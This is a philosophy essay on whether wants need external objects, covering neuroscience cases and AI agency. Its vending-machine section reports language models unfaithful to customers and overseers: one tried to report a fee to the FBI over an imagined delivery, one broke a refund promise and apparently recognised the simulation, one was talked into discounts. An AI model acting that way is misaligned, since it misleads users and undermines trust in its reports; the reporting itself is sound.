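Twin Earth and the arthritis case support the conclusion that surroundings help determine what a want is about. They don't support the different and much stronger conclusion that there is no want without surroundings, because both members of the pair in each example want or fear something. *Interview With Tyler Burge* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014) describes Burge's position as a claim about how we individuate (classify and tell apart) many, but not all, of a creature's kinds of mental state.

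Davidson's sunburn comparison helps show the gap between the conclusions. Sunburn is a condition of the skin, but a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Likewise, a review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that meanings are in the head, although external reality partly determines which meanings they are. Nobody could be sunburned without a sun, and perhaps nobody could want water, in Putnam's sense, without water or at least some knowledge of it. But a lamp can burn skin in exactly the same way, and a creature that has never encountered water might still want something.

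To conclude that the duplicate wants nothing at all, we need the further premise that only history can give any state an object. Davidson, Millikan and Dretske each defend a version of this premise. Their best argument is that a state's history explains how it can be *wrong*, which the inner state alone does not obviously explain. The duplicate at the picnic table is evidence against the premise, because she seems to want a drink and to fail when she spills it.

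But she doesn't refute the externality requirement, even for whole beings, because her first want concerns a real glass. A counterexample would have to be something like a brain that forms by chance in empty space, in exactly the state of the thirsty woman's brain as she looks at a bottle, and lasts for a second. None of its wants could ever have an external object. If Horgan and Tienson are right, it still wants a drink during that second. Twin Earth gives no reason to deny this, and those who deny it rely on the same premise about history that implies the woman at the picnic table is reaching for nothing.

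## The dreamer, the paralysed patient and the disconnected hemisphere

If a being's wants get their objects from its history, a person who loses touch with the world should still be able to want things. An older argument against this is that willing itself involves meeting something outside oneself. When someone pushes against a stuck door, she feels her effort and the door's resistance together. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce used this example in 1903 and held that there is no effort without resistance. In 1890 the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey had traced our belief in an external world to similar experiences, in which something resists our impulse to move. Both were developing an idea of the early nineteenth-century French philosopher Maine de Biran, who thought that we first know ourselves through the feeling of effort.

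If the argument works, every effort brings us into contact with something other than our will. But that thing need not be outside the body. For Maine de Biran it was mainly the person's own body, and a woman who raises her arm in an empty room feels the arm's weight. It need not even be physical, since someone who tries to stop brooding over an insult is struggling with his own thoughts. John Dewey's *The Psychology of Effort* (1897) describes a theory on which resisting temptation involves the same kind of effort as lifting a stone.

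### Willing without feeling any resistance

In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James collected cases that cast doubt on the argument. Adolf Strümpell, a German doctor, had a young patient who could sense nothing except through his right eye and left ear. With the boy's eyes bandaged, the doctors carried him about the room and bent his limbs into strange positions without his noticing. When they held his fingers still, he thought he was opening and closing his hand. When another patient had his eyes shut and someone stopped him from moving a limb, he thought it had gone where he meant it to go.

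A third patient, L., had no feeling in his arms but could still move them. Two researchers handed him two bottles weighing 250 grams each and a third, full of mercury, weighing 1,850 grams. He said they were all alike. When he squeezed a stick of hard wood and then a crumpled newspaper, he felt no difference in resistance and did not realise that he was holding anything.

James was attacking a different idea, that we directly feel the energy going from the brain to the muscles. If we did, L. should have noticed that the heavy bottle took more energy to hold. James concluded that feelings of effort come from sensations in the muscles, joints and other parts of the body.

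Still, his cases count against the argument from resistance. When Strümpell's patient tried to close his hand, the doctor's grip resisted him, but he felt nothing in the way and could not learn from his willing that the doctor was there. Peirce could reply that the patient willed the movement without feeling any effort. If so, the argument is about effort, and willing can occur without it.

James did think that willing depends on earlier sensations. In his view, a person cannot will a movement until she knows what it feels like, and she can learn this only by first making the movement involuntarily. This is a formative requirement, but past experience of one's own body is enough to meet it.

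### Tennis in a scanner

Unlike L., who could move without feeling, some patients can hear but cannot move. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 2006 study by Adrian Owen and colleagues of a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe brain injury. Patients in this state are awake at times, but their behaviour shows no sign of awareness. The researchers put her in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Imagining tennis activated an area involved in planning movements, and imagining the walk activated areas involved in navigation. According to *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness*, her brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy people doing the same tasks.

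The usual procedure makes it unlikely that the word "tennis" set off this activity automatically, without her trying to do anything. *Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness* describes a later study of 22 patients, in which each patient heard the word "tennis" and had to keep imagining a game for 30 seconds, then heard "relax" and had to rest for 30 seconds. They did this five times. An automatic reaction to a word would probably fade long before the 30 seconds ended.

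Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues tested 54 patients in 2010, 23 of them in a vegetative state. Five of the 54 could change their brain activity on request, including four in a vegetative state. *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies* reports that one patient also answered simple questions by using one kind of imagery for "yes" and another for "no". Some of the other 49 may have been aware. Bayne, Seth and Massimini point out in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) that a conscious patient can fail such a test because brain damage keeps her from hearing or following the instructions.

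If these patients were doing what they seemed to be doing, willing doesn't require the ability to move. The young woman was trying to imagine a game, and there was no court, ball or opponent. But she may also have been trying to please the researchers, who were external to her, so her case is not a clear exception to the requirement that willing have an external object.

This case also fits the triggering reading of the causal requirement, because a spoken word set off each attempt. Every test that works by giving instructions has this limitation, since it can detect a will only in people who still receive the instructions.

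### Sums in a dream

During a dream, the brain blocks most signals from the senses and stops most muscles from moving. People still report wanting and fearing things in dreams, such as wanting to catch a train that doesn't exist. A sceptic could say that they invent these feelings when they wake up.

In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (2021), Konkoly, Appel and colleagues avoided this problem by questioning people while they were dreaming. REM sleep is the stage in which most vivid dreams occur. Four teams, in the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands, tried to communicate with 36 people during lucid dreams, in which the dreamer knows she is dreaming. The participants had practised receiving questions by sound, light or touch and answering with eye or facial movements, but they did not know what the questions would be.

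One participant, a 19-year-old American, had experienced only two lucid dreams before. During a nap he moved his eyes left and right three times, the agreed signal that he was in a lucid dream. A researcher asked him what 8 minus 6 was, and within three seconds he moved his eyes left and right twice. He gave the same answer when the researcher repeated the question.

Most attempts failed, but the successes were much more common when the dreamer had signalled first:

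| Response | After a lucidity signal (158 attempts) | No sign of a lucid dream (379 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| Incorrect | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Unclear | 17.7% | 2.9% |
| None | 60.1% | 96.6% |

The 29 correct answers in the first column came from only six people. Some researchers also doubt that people who signal are fully asleep. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* claims that signalling almost always goes with arousal from sleep, in which the dreamer regains some of the control she has when awake. Konkoly and colleagues had independent experts check the recordings, and the experts unanimously placed 26 of the 29 correct answers in REM sleep. But the team accepts that parts of the brain might be in different states at the same time, so the experts' verdict may not settle the question.

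Like Owen's patient, these dreamers were responding to input. Some heard the questions as if from a radio in the dream. Another experiment comes closer to willing without a prompt. *The new science of sleep* describes lucid dreamers who signalled from inside a scanner that they were about to clench a hand in the dream, first the left and then the right. Researchers compared their brain activity with the activity that accompanies real clenching. Before falling asleep, the dreamers had agreed to do this, but nothing outside told them when to begin. Their hands didn't close, but otherwise they were in much the same position as people who press a button when they feel like it.

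Ordinary dreams are better evidence about feeling, since nobody has asked the dreamer to be afraid. A nightmare about a flood can begin in a quiet room when there is no flood. It may still weakly satisfy the counterfactual reading, because a loud enough noise would change or end the dream.

### Conscious and almost cut off

Bayne and colleagues discuss several conditions in which people lose more contact with the world than dreamers do. At certain doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from both the surroundings and the body, so that surgeons can operate, but some patients have vivid and even terrifying experiences. Their terror doesn't seem to depend on what the surgeon is doing. The drug is an external trigger, but only in the same uninteresting sense as an electrode in the brain.

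Guillain–Barré syndrome is a more useful example because it mainly damages the nerves outside the brain. In the worst cases the patient cannot move at all, even to blink, and most signals from the senses do not reach the brain. Doctors can mistake this state for brain death, but the limited recordings available show brain activity that is normal for a waking person or only slightly slow. Some patients who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while completely paralysed, and many patients report intense hallucinations early in the illness.

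These patients lost most of their coupling with the world but kept their feelings. We know this partly because the loss was partial and temporary, so they could tell others what they had felt.

### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues use the phrase "islands of awareness" for consciousness that neither receives anything from the senses nor can express itself in movement. They consider whether one might exist in a brain outside its body, a surgically isolated part of a living brain, or brain tissue grown in a laboratory. In 2019 researchers at Yale restored circulation and some activity at the synapses in pigs' brains kept outside the body, up to four hours after death. They found no organised activity across the whole brain, but they had used a solution that suppresses it.

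Even an island would not be completely isolated. Blood still flows through an isolated part of the brain, bringing oxygen and presumably hormones and drugs. If the boundary is at the tissue itself, these are external influences. But an island has no way of perceiving the world or acting on it.

Surgeons already isolate parts of living brains in an operation called hemispherotomy, which treats severe epilepsy that drugs can't control. They cut the connections between the diseased half of the brain and everything else, including the other half, and leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient can still talk and act using the other half, but nobody can ask the isolated half anything.

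#### Recordings from ten children

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports on scalp recordings from ten children before and after such surgery. Surgeons isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The later recordings were made about 7 to 35 months after the operation. The children were awake, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons to help them keep still.

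The researchers looked for slow waves, which rise and fall less than twice a second and are typical of deep sleep. They also measured how steeply the power of the brain's activity falls as its frequency rises. If power falls with the square of the frequency, activity at 10 cycles per second has a hundredth of the power of activity at 1 cycle per second, and if it falls with the cube, a thousandth. The decline tends to be steeper when people are unconscious.

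After surgery, the decline became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children. It reached values between those of the two deeper stages of dreamless-type sleep in a comparison group of 44 children, while activity in the connected half still resembled wakefulness. Part of a child's brain was therefore in a state resembling deep sleep while she watched a cartoon, and it had probably been in that state for months or years.

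It resembled normal sleep, but the slow waves were smaller and longer than usual, and there were no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

#### What the slow waves leave open

Colombo and colleagues conclude that the isolated cortex probably has little or no awareness. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, but people do sometimes have experiences in deep sleep. In one large survey they cite, people reported no experience in only about 70% of cases from the deepest stage. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while they are awake and conscious. Electrodes on the scalp can also miss small areas of wakeful activity.

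Results from brain scans have been more hopeful. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found activity in two children's isolated hemispheres that resembled that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy people to look for the default-mode network, a set of regions that work together when people daydream, remember or think about the future. In the eight patients whose isolated hemispheres were intact enough to examine, the network was still there, although the usual opposition between its activity and that of other regions was weaker.

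Bauer and colleagues regard this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Its necessity is doubtful, because Colombo and colleagues note that psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network during vivid experiences. The network can also survive in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so an isolated hemisphere could show both the network and slow waves. A more direct test of consciousness would be to stimulate the tissue with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is, though Bayne and colleagues warn that stimulation is risky in a brain prone to epilepsy.

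If the isolated hemisphere is unaware, the reason could be that awareness requires contact with the world. It could also be that the surgery cuts the cortex off from the brainstem and thalamus, which help to keep it awake. The recordings suggest that this second loss matters more. The two hemispheres were disconnected from each other, but activity did not slow significantly in the one that kept its links to the deeper structures. The Guillain–Barré patients support the same conclusion, since they lost most of their contact with the world but had intact brainstems and nearly normal brain activity.

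Bayne and colleagues distinguish two possible roles for the deeper structures. They might only activate the cortex, in which case artificial stimulation could perhaps do the same for an isolated hemisphere. Or their activity might be part of consciousness itself, in which case isolated cortex could never be conscious, although a whole isolated brain could be. Either way, the isolated hemisphere would be unconscious because it lacked the contribution of these structures, not because it had lost contact with the outside world.

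Even if the isolated cortex were found to be aware, that would not show that it wanted anything. Bayne and colleagues say their proposed measures might reveal that an island is conscious without revealing what it is conscious of. Experiencing a faint glow of colour would be enough for awareness, and that experience need not come with any wish or pleasure.

### Tissue that never had a world

These cases count strongly against the view that feeling needs a present trigger, and somewhat less strongly against the same view about willing. They hardly bear on the formative reading, because the subjects all had earlier experience of the world. Owen's patient knew what tennis was, the dreamers had learned arithmetic, and even the isolated hemispheres had usually spent years connected to eyes and hands.

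Brain organoids would be a better test. Researchers grow these small three-dimensional structures from human stem cells, and they develop some features of an embryonic brain. By 2020 organoids had produced electrical waves somewhat like those of premature babies, though they had no blood vessels and lacked a brain's overall layout. Bayne and colleagues leave open whether organoids could be conscious. They note that an organoid has never interacted with the world, and such interaction may be necessary for consciousness to develop, but it has also never suffered the damage that surgery does to a hemisphere.

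Some later organoids have had contact with the world through an animal. In 2022 Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues reported transplanting human organoids into the brains of newborn rats. Cells in the transplants responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers, and after training, stimulating the transplants with light made the rats seek a reward. Presumably it was the rat that wanted the reward. The experiment shows that such tissue can become part of an animal that wants things, but it is not evidence that the tissue wanted anything while it was in a dish.

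It would be hard to recognise a want in an organoid. Researchers have checked their measures of consciousness mainly against what adults report, including adults who have just woken up, and the same activity might mean something different in an organoid. An organoid also has no earlier behaviour to compare with. Researchers could interpret the pattern of activity in Owen's patient because healthy people produce the same pattern and can say what they are doing.

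One of the eight patients in Bauer's study comes a little closer to a being with no past. Surgeons isolated one of her hemispheres before her first birthday, and the researchers scanned her when she was 16. That hemisphere had been in contact with the world for less than a year, and her illness had presumably disturbed most of that contact. But the published result is a pattern across the eight patients, so it doesn't establish that her isolated hemisphere had the network, let alone that it was aware.

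People who lose their sight as adults can go on seeing things in dreams, whereas people blind from birth usually report no visual images. Past visual contact with objects seems to determine what a dreamer can see. But people blind from birth still want and fear things in their dreams, because they have learned from their other senses. Nobody has been able to find out whether someone who had never had any senses would dream, want or fear anything.

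## The agent in a simulated world

Nobody can raise a person without senses to find out whether she would want anything, but programmers can build a system that has never dealt with anything outside a computer and record its entire history. Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and come to repeat the ones that lead to reward.

### A row of five squares

A simple example is a system that moves along a row of five squares, starting on the second from the left. At each step it receives an observation (which square it is on), chooses an action (left or right) and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on its observation. Reaching the right end earns a reward of 1, and reaching the left end earns 0.5. Either one ends the trial, and all other moves earn 0.

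Designers usually make a reward count for less the later it arrives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the field's customary assumptions. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The left-hand reward arrives on the first step and is worth the full 0.5. The right-hand reward of 1 arrives on the third step, two steps later, so at the start it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The best policy is therefore to go right, although the first two moves earn nothing.

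The system has to discover this. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains a common method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much each move on each square is worth. After every move, the system works out how wrong its estimate was:

error = reward + 0.9 × (estimated value of the best next move) − (old estimate)

Suppose all the estimates start at zero, the system corrects the whole error each time (real systems usually correct part of it), and its first three trips to the right-hand end go straight there. Its estimates for moving right are then:

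| After trip | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Credit for the reward passes back one move per trip. After the third trip, the system assigns a value of 0.81 to going right from the start. If it has also tried going left, it assigns that a value of 0.5, so from then on it goes right.

### Is the square outside the system?

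The right-hand square is a number in a computer's memory, perhaps on the same chip as the system that seeks it. The system has no skin or skull to mark its boundary. Reinforcement learning instead defines the environment as whatever sends the agent observations and rewards. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* treats the reward as part of what the agent perceives. By this standard the square is external, but so is the part of an animal's brain that makes food rewarding.

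The mathematics doesn't require the boundary between agent and environment to be in any particular place. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent as a function that turns a history of signals into an action, and an environment as a function that turns such a history into an observation. They point out that swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a boundary the first of four conditions for agency, so redrawing the boundary can change which systems count as agents.

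The system also may not want the square. If the programmer moves the larger reward to the left end, a system that is still learning will eventually go left, which suggests that it wants reward, whichever square provides it. If the programmer switches off learning and then removes all the rewards, the system keeps going right, much like the cat at the empty mousehole.

The philosopher David Chalmers has given the best-known defence of treating such squares as real, in *The Virtual and the Real* (2017) and *Reality+* (2022). He holds that virtual objects are digital objects, which are data structures realised by physical processes in a computer. One of his arguments is that virtual objects can affect each other and the people who use the program. Since the data structures really produce these effects, the virtual objects are the data structures. The right-hand square has effects of this kind,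 because the computer sends a reward of 1 when the system's stored position matches that square's number.

Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman replied in 2019 that virtual objects are fictions. On their view the data exist, but only as a prop for make-believe, like a tree stump that children treat as a bear. This is plausible for a person playing a computer game, who knows that the treasure she is hunting is pretend. It is less plausible for the system in the row, which isn't pretending anything and has never encountered any other kind of square. Chalmers thinks that someone who had spent her whole life in a simulation would use "tree" to refer to digital trees, much as Putnam suggested for his brain in a vat. If he is right, the digital square is at least as good a candidate for the system's object as the digital tree is for hers.

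That would satisfy the externality requirement, but very cheaply. Any program whose parts exchange data would have external objects too.

A critic can accept that the square is real but object that nothing in the row matters to the program. The reward is good for the program only in the sense that training promotes whatever behaviour earns it. If the programmer types a minus sign so that the right-hand square earns −1, the program will learn to avoid that square and be no worse off than before. Sugar, by contrast, feeds a bacterium whether or not the bacterium swims towards it, and a bacterium with a mutation that made it avoid sugar might starve.

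This objection seems right, but it is about the agent's lack of need rather than about simulation. A wheeled robot that received the same numbers in a real corridor would have no more at stake, so making the square physical would not answer the objection.

### Butlin on how learning gives a system goals

Butlin thinks a system can have goals without biological needs if it has the right kind of history. He starts from Dretske's view that behaviour counts as action if the system learned it in the way that Dretske's rat learned to press the lever when the light was on. He objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets this condition. In training, AlexNet receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category, then receives the correct label and adjusts its connections. Some pattern of activity inside it comes to correlate with pandas, and because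 of this comes to produce the answer "panda". But AlexNet only performs a function, as a heart does, and isn't pursuing anything.

The moves of the system in the row affect what it observes next, whereas AlexNet's answers don't affect which picture it sees next. Also unlike AlexNet, the system isn't told the correct answer, so it has to find out what its moves lead to. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. On his account, an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The estimate of 0.81 for the first move shows this sensitivity, since that move brings no reward itself.

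Butlin then argues that such a history can make the goal the system's own. Learning resembles the natural selection that gives a heart its function, because both preserve whatever has had the right effects. He proposes that some such histories give functions to parts, while others give goals to whole systems. If a fault makes the trained system go left, the system has failed by a standard that comes from its own history.

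Butlin accepts some surprising consequences. A program that receives a complete map from its programmer and calculates the best route isn't an agent, because it has learned nothing. A program trained like AlexNet to copy the row system's moves isn't an agent either, even if it copies them perfectly. Butlin also agrees with Millikan about Swampman, at least in denying that he would immediately be an agent.

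The verdict on the copy resembles the claim that the thirsty woman's accidental duplicate isn't reaching for her glass. It is easier to accept here, probably because few people feel sure that the original program wants anything. Another objection is that the goal may belong to the programmer, since she chose the rewards, just as the goal of sinking ships belongs to the navy. But no animal chose to find food rewarding either. The row system also learned about the first move from its own trials, and the programmer need not have known what it learned.

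Butlin's theory is a formative requirement, but it adds that the system and its environment must have influenced each other while the system was learning. Shaping alone isn't enough, since AlexNet's surroundings shaped it too. The theory doesn't require the environment to be physical. One of his main examples is DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with the score as its reward.

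Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) object in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that the field has plenty of theory about environments but lacks the most important part, a formal theory of the agent. They want to base one on thermodynamic theories of the origin of life, which would presumably bring back something like Jonas's emphasis on metabolism.

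### If its actions had other effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that an experimenter could carry out. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it means to with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

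0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Trying to go left then gives the better chance, 0.7. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the new ice, and that is after the cheese, will switch to trying to go left. The experimenter can also move the cheese. If the mouse's policy changes in response to both, it is choosing its moves for their effect on getting the cheese.

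This is a stricter kind of counterfactual dependence than the earlier examples needed. A heater with an outdoor thermometer gives more heat when the weather is colder, which is enough for directive correlation. But if someone rewired it so that turning it up cooled the house, it would still turn itself up in cold weather. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about thermostats. An existing thermostat isn't an agent on their definition, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled the room.

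In the row of five squares, the experimenter could swap the effects of the two commands, so that "right" moves the system left. A system in training would soon learn to use "left" instead. A system whose policy the programmer has frozen would go on choosing "right" and end up at the left-hand end every time, with 0.5. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the policy it produces generally isn't. ("Generally" matters, because some frozen policies have a memory and can adjust during a trial.)

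Butlin disagrees, arguing that a system that can no longer learn is still an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. Both sides seem partly right. The frozen system's first move makes sense only as a step towards the right-hand reward, and its history explains why it makes that move. But if it would go on choosing "right" for ever while ending up on the left, it is hard to say that it is *trying* to get to the right-hand end now. One could say that it has a goal but can no longer adapt its behaviour to reach it.

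The test also depends on how the experimenter describes the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the cheese but includes the mouse's position, the position will look like the mouse's goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that problems like this make it impossible to measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises a related measure, proposed by Matt MacDermott and colleagues in 2024, which rates a system by how well one can predict its behaviour if one assumes it is pursuing a given goal. If there is no cheese in the grid, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that is searching for it scores no higher than one that is wandering about. The 1943 definition of purpose has the same problem with absent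 objects. The obvious remedy is to put cheese in the grid and observe what the mouse does, which is the kind of experiment Kenton and colleagues recommend.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal need not be wholly inside the agent. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese but be aware only of searching for something yellow. This example, like that of water on Twin Earth, may show that the mouse's surroundings help determine its goal, but it gives no reason to think that a mouse without those surroundings would have no goal.

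### Plasticity and empowerment

Abel and colleagues measure the influence between an agent and its environment in each direction. Plasticity is how much the agent's observations influence its actions, and empowerment is how much its actions influence its later observations. They measure both in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. They calculate plasticity by adding up, over time, how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions already reveal.

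"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that an agent's plasticity exactly equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment exactly equals the environment's plasticity. It also proves that an agent's plasticity and empowerment limit each other over the same stretch of time. The paper illustrates this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end a random process controls the light, and in the room at the other end the lever does. The mouse can learn something new from a light it doesn't control, but the more fully its lever determines the light, the less it can learn from it.

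Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. Their proposal would define agency by environmental coupling, so it is a good test of how much of agency coupling can explain.

Nothing in the row of five squares happens by chance, so anyone who knows the system's earlier moves can work out which square it is on. Its observations therefore add no information, and its plasticity is zero, even while it is learning. Abel and colleagues accept that this result holds in every deterministic environment and that it may seem puzzling. They explain that an environment which could not have gone differently gives the agent nothing to react to. One can avoid the result by measuring plasticity over a range of possible environments, or by measuring effects on the agent's memory or policy instead of its actions. If the row were icy, the system would have some plasticity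 as it learned, but a fixed policy of always going right would still have none.

The equality between plasticity and empowerment creates a bigger problem. If an agent has some of both, so does its environment, which makes the environment an agent too. This is fine in Abel and colleagues' example of Alice and Bob playing poker, where each is the other's environment, but very strange when the environment is a row of icy squares. Two-way influence is symmetrical, but an agent can apparently have a goal without its environment having one. Abel and colleagues leave a full analysis of agency for later work, and their measures may be useful whatever the result of that analysis.

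The three proposals give different answers about the same systems. Some of these answers are the authors' own, and others follow from their definitions:

| System | Butlin | Kenton and colleagues | Abel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still learning, on an icy row | Agent, increasingly as it learns | Agent | Agent |
| Trained, then frozen | Agent | Generally not | Agent if its observations still affect its moves |
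| Copy trained like AlexNet | Not an agent | Generally not | Same as the system it copies |
| Thermostat in changeable weather | Not an agent | Not without its designers | Agent |

### Two animats that catch the same blocks

Another approach is to examine how a system's parts affect each other, leaving aside its relations to its surroundings. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes artificial creatures, called animats, in a simulated world 16 squares wide and 36 high. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and an animat at the bottom must move sideways to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain is a network of up to eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them.

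Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations. In each generation, animats that correctly caught or avoided more blocks were more likely to leave descendants, and random mutations altered their wiring. By the end, 13 of the 50 populations had produced animats that never made a mistake.

Albantakis compares two of these perfect animats. In one, signals go only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the other, two hidden elements also send signals to each other, so each constrains what the other does. She applies integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness, which uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. The forward-only network has a Φ of zero, and Albantakis describes it as a cascade of switches with no boundary of its own. The two connected elements have a Φ above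 zero, so she counts them as a causally autonomous entity. The entity doesn't include the sensors or motors, because the sensors receive nothing from the rest of the network and the motors send nothing back to it.

Both animats evolved through the same kind of selection and respond to the same blocks equally well, so no version of the externality or causal requirement can distinguish them. If only one of them could have goals of its own, the reason has to be internal. Albantakis concludes that we should ask what a system is rather than what it does.

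She says animats are still a long way from having goals, and doesn't claim that the integrated one has them. Integration doesn't seem to have helped with this task, since only six of the 13 successful populations evolved any feedback connections. In a harder task (catch sizes 3 and 6, avoid 4 and 5), the animats evolved more integrated networks. But a network without feedback connections can in principle do any task if it has enough elements and time.

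It is not obvious why feedback between two switches should make such a difference, and someone who rejects integrated information theory has little reason to think it does. Defenders of the theory have a further problem with simulations, because they generally hold that simulating an integrated network does not make an ordinary computer integrated. If they are right, the integrated "brain" exists only in the description of the program.

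### A vending machine, simulated and real

Companies have recently given much larger systems the same kind of job inside and outside a simulation. In February 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published *Vending-Bench*, a test in which a language model (a program that generates text) runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It can search for products, email suppliers, set prices and keep notes, and it directs a second program that stocks the machine. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, while a formula calculates sales from the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

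The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs. A person finished with $844 in a single attempt. But the model's worst run ended with $476. In one failed run, it acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, then tried to close the business and report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

Later models did much better. In November 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version with a simulated year of trading and suppliers who try to overcharge. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average. The model also promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it. Andon Labs thought the model had probably worked out that it was in a simulation.

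In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The model ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts. At one point it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

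In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which it switched to newer models, gave them better tools for tracking costs and customers, added a second model as a manager, and opened shops in New York and London. The business then rarely lost money in a week. Anthropic credited this improvement more to fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, than to the manager. Staff could still mislead the shopkeeper, and a similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom lost more than $1,000 after journalists persuaded it to give its stock away.

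The simulation and the test with real goods used different models and had different customers, so we can't conclude that the model selling real goods failed because they were real. In the simulation, a formula determined drink purchases, so no customer could ask for a discount. If the simulated customers had argued as Anthropic's staff did, the model would probably have given in to them too.

### Alike inside, different outside

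Suppose the same model receives the same message in the office and in the simulation, saying that the machine sold a can of cola this morning. If the earlier messages and any random choices inside the program have also been the same, the program goes through exactly the same steps and orders more cola. The office machine sold an actual can, whereas in the simulation only a number went down by one.

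If digital objects count as external, both systems meet the externality requirement, so it doesn't distinguish between them. If only ordinary physical things count, the system in the office may want to sell cola while the one in the simulation wants nothing. An engineer could then create or destroy a want by switching a system's feed between the office and the simulation, although nothing inside the system would change and nobody reading its messages could tell.

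A defender can say that other facts about a person also depend on things outside him. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby in another city, even if he hasn't heard the news. Likewise, whether the system wants *that can* may depend on whether there is a can. But becoming an uncle doesn't explain anything the man does before he finds out. A want is supposed to explain why someone acts, and the best explanation of the cola order is the same in both settings.

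Project Vend also shows how hard the strict version would be to apply. The model emailed what it took to be wholesalers, but its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model. The strict version would imply that the model had wants about the cans in the fridge but perhaps not about the company it thought supplied them. It is simpler to say that the model was in the same kind of state about both and was mistaken about one. The difference between a real shop and a simulated one still matters to other people, since only the real one can lose somebody's money.

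### Practising in a world of its own

In all these simulations, the programmer supplied the world, but some systems learn one themselves. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) defines the usual kind of world model as one that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A system with a good world model can practise in it instead of in the real environment.

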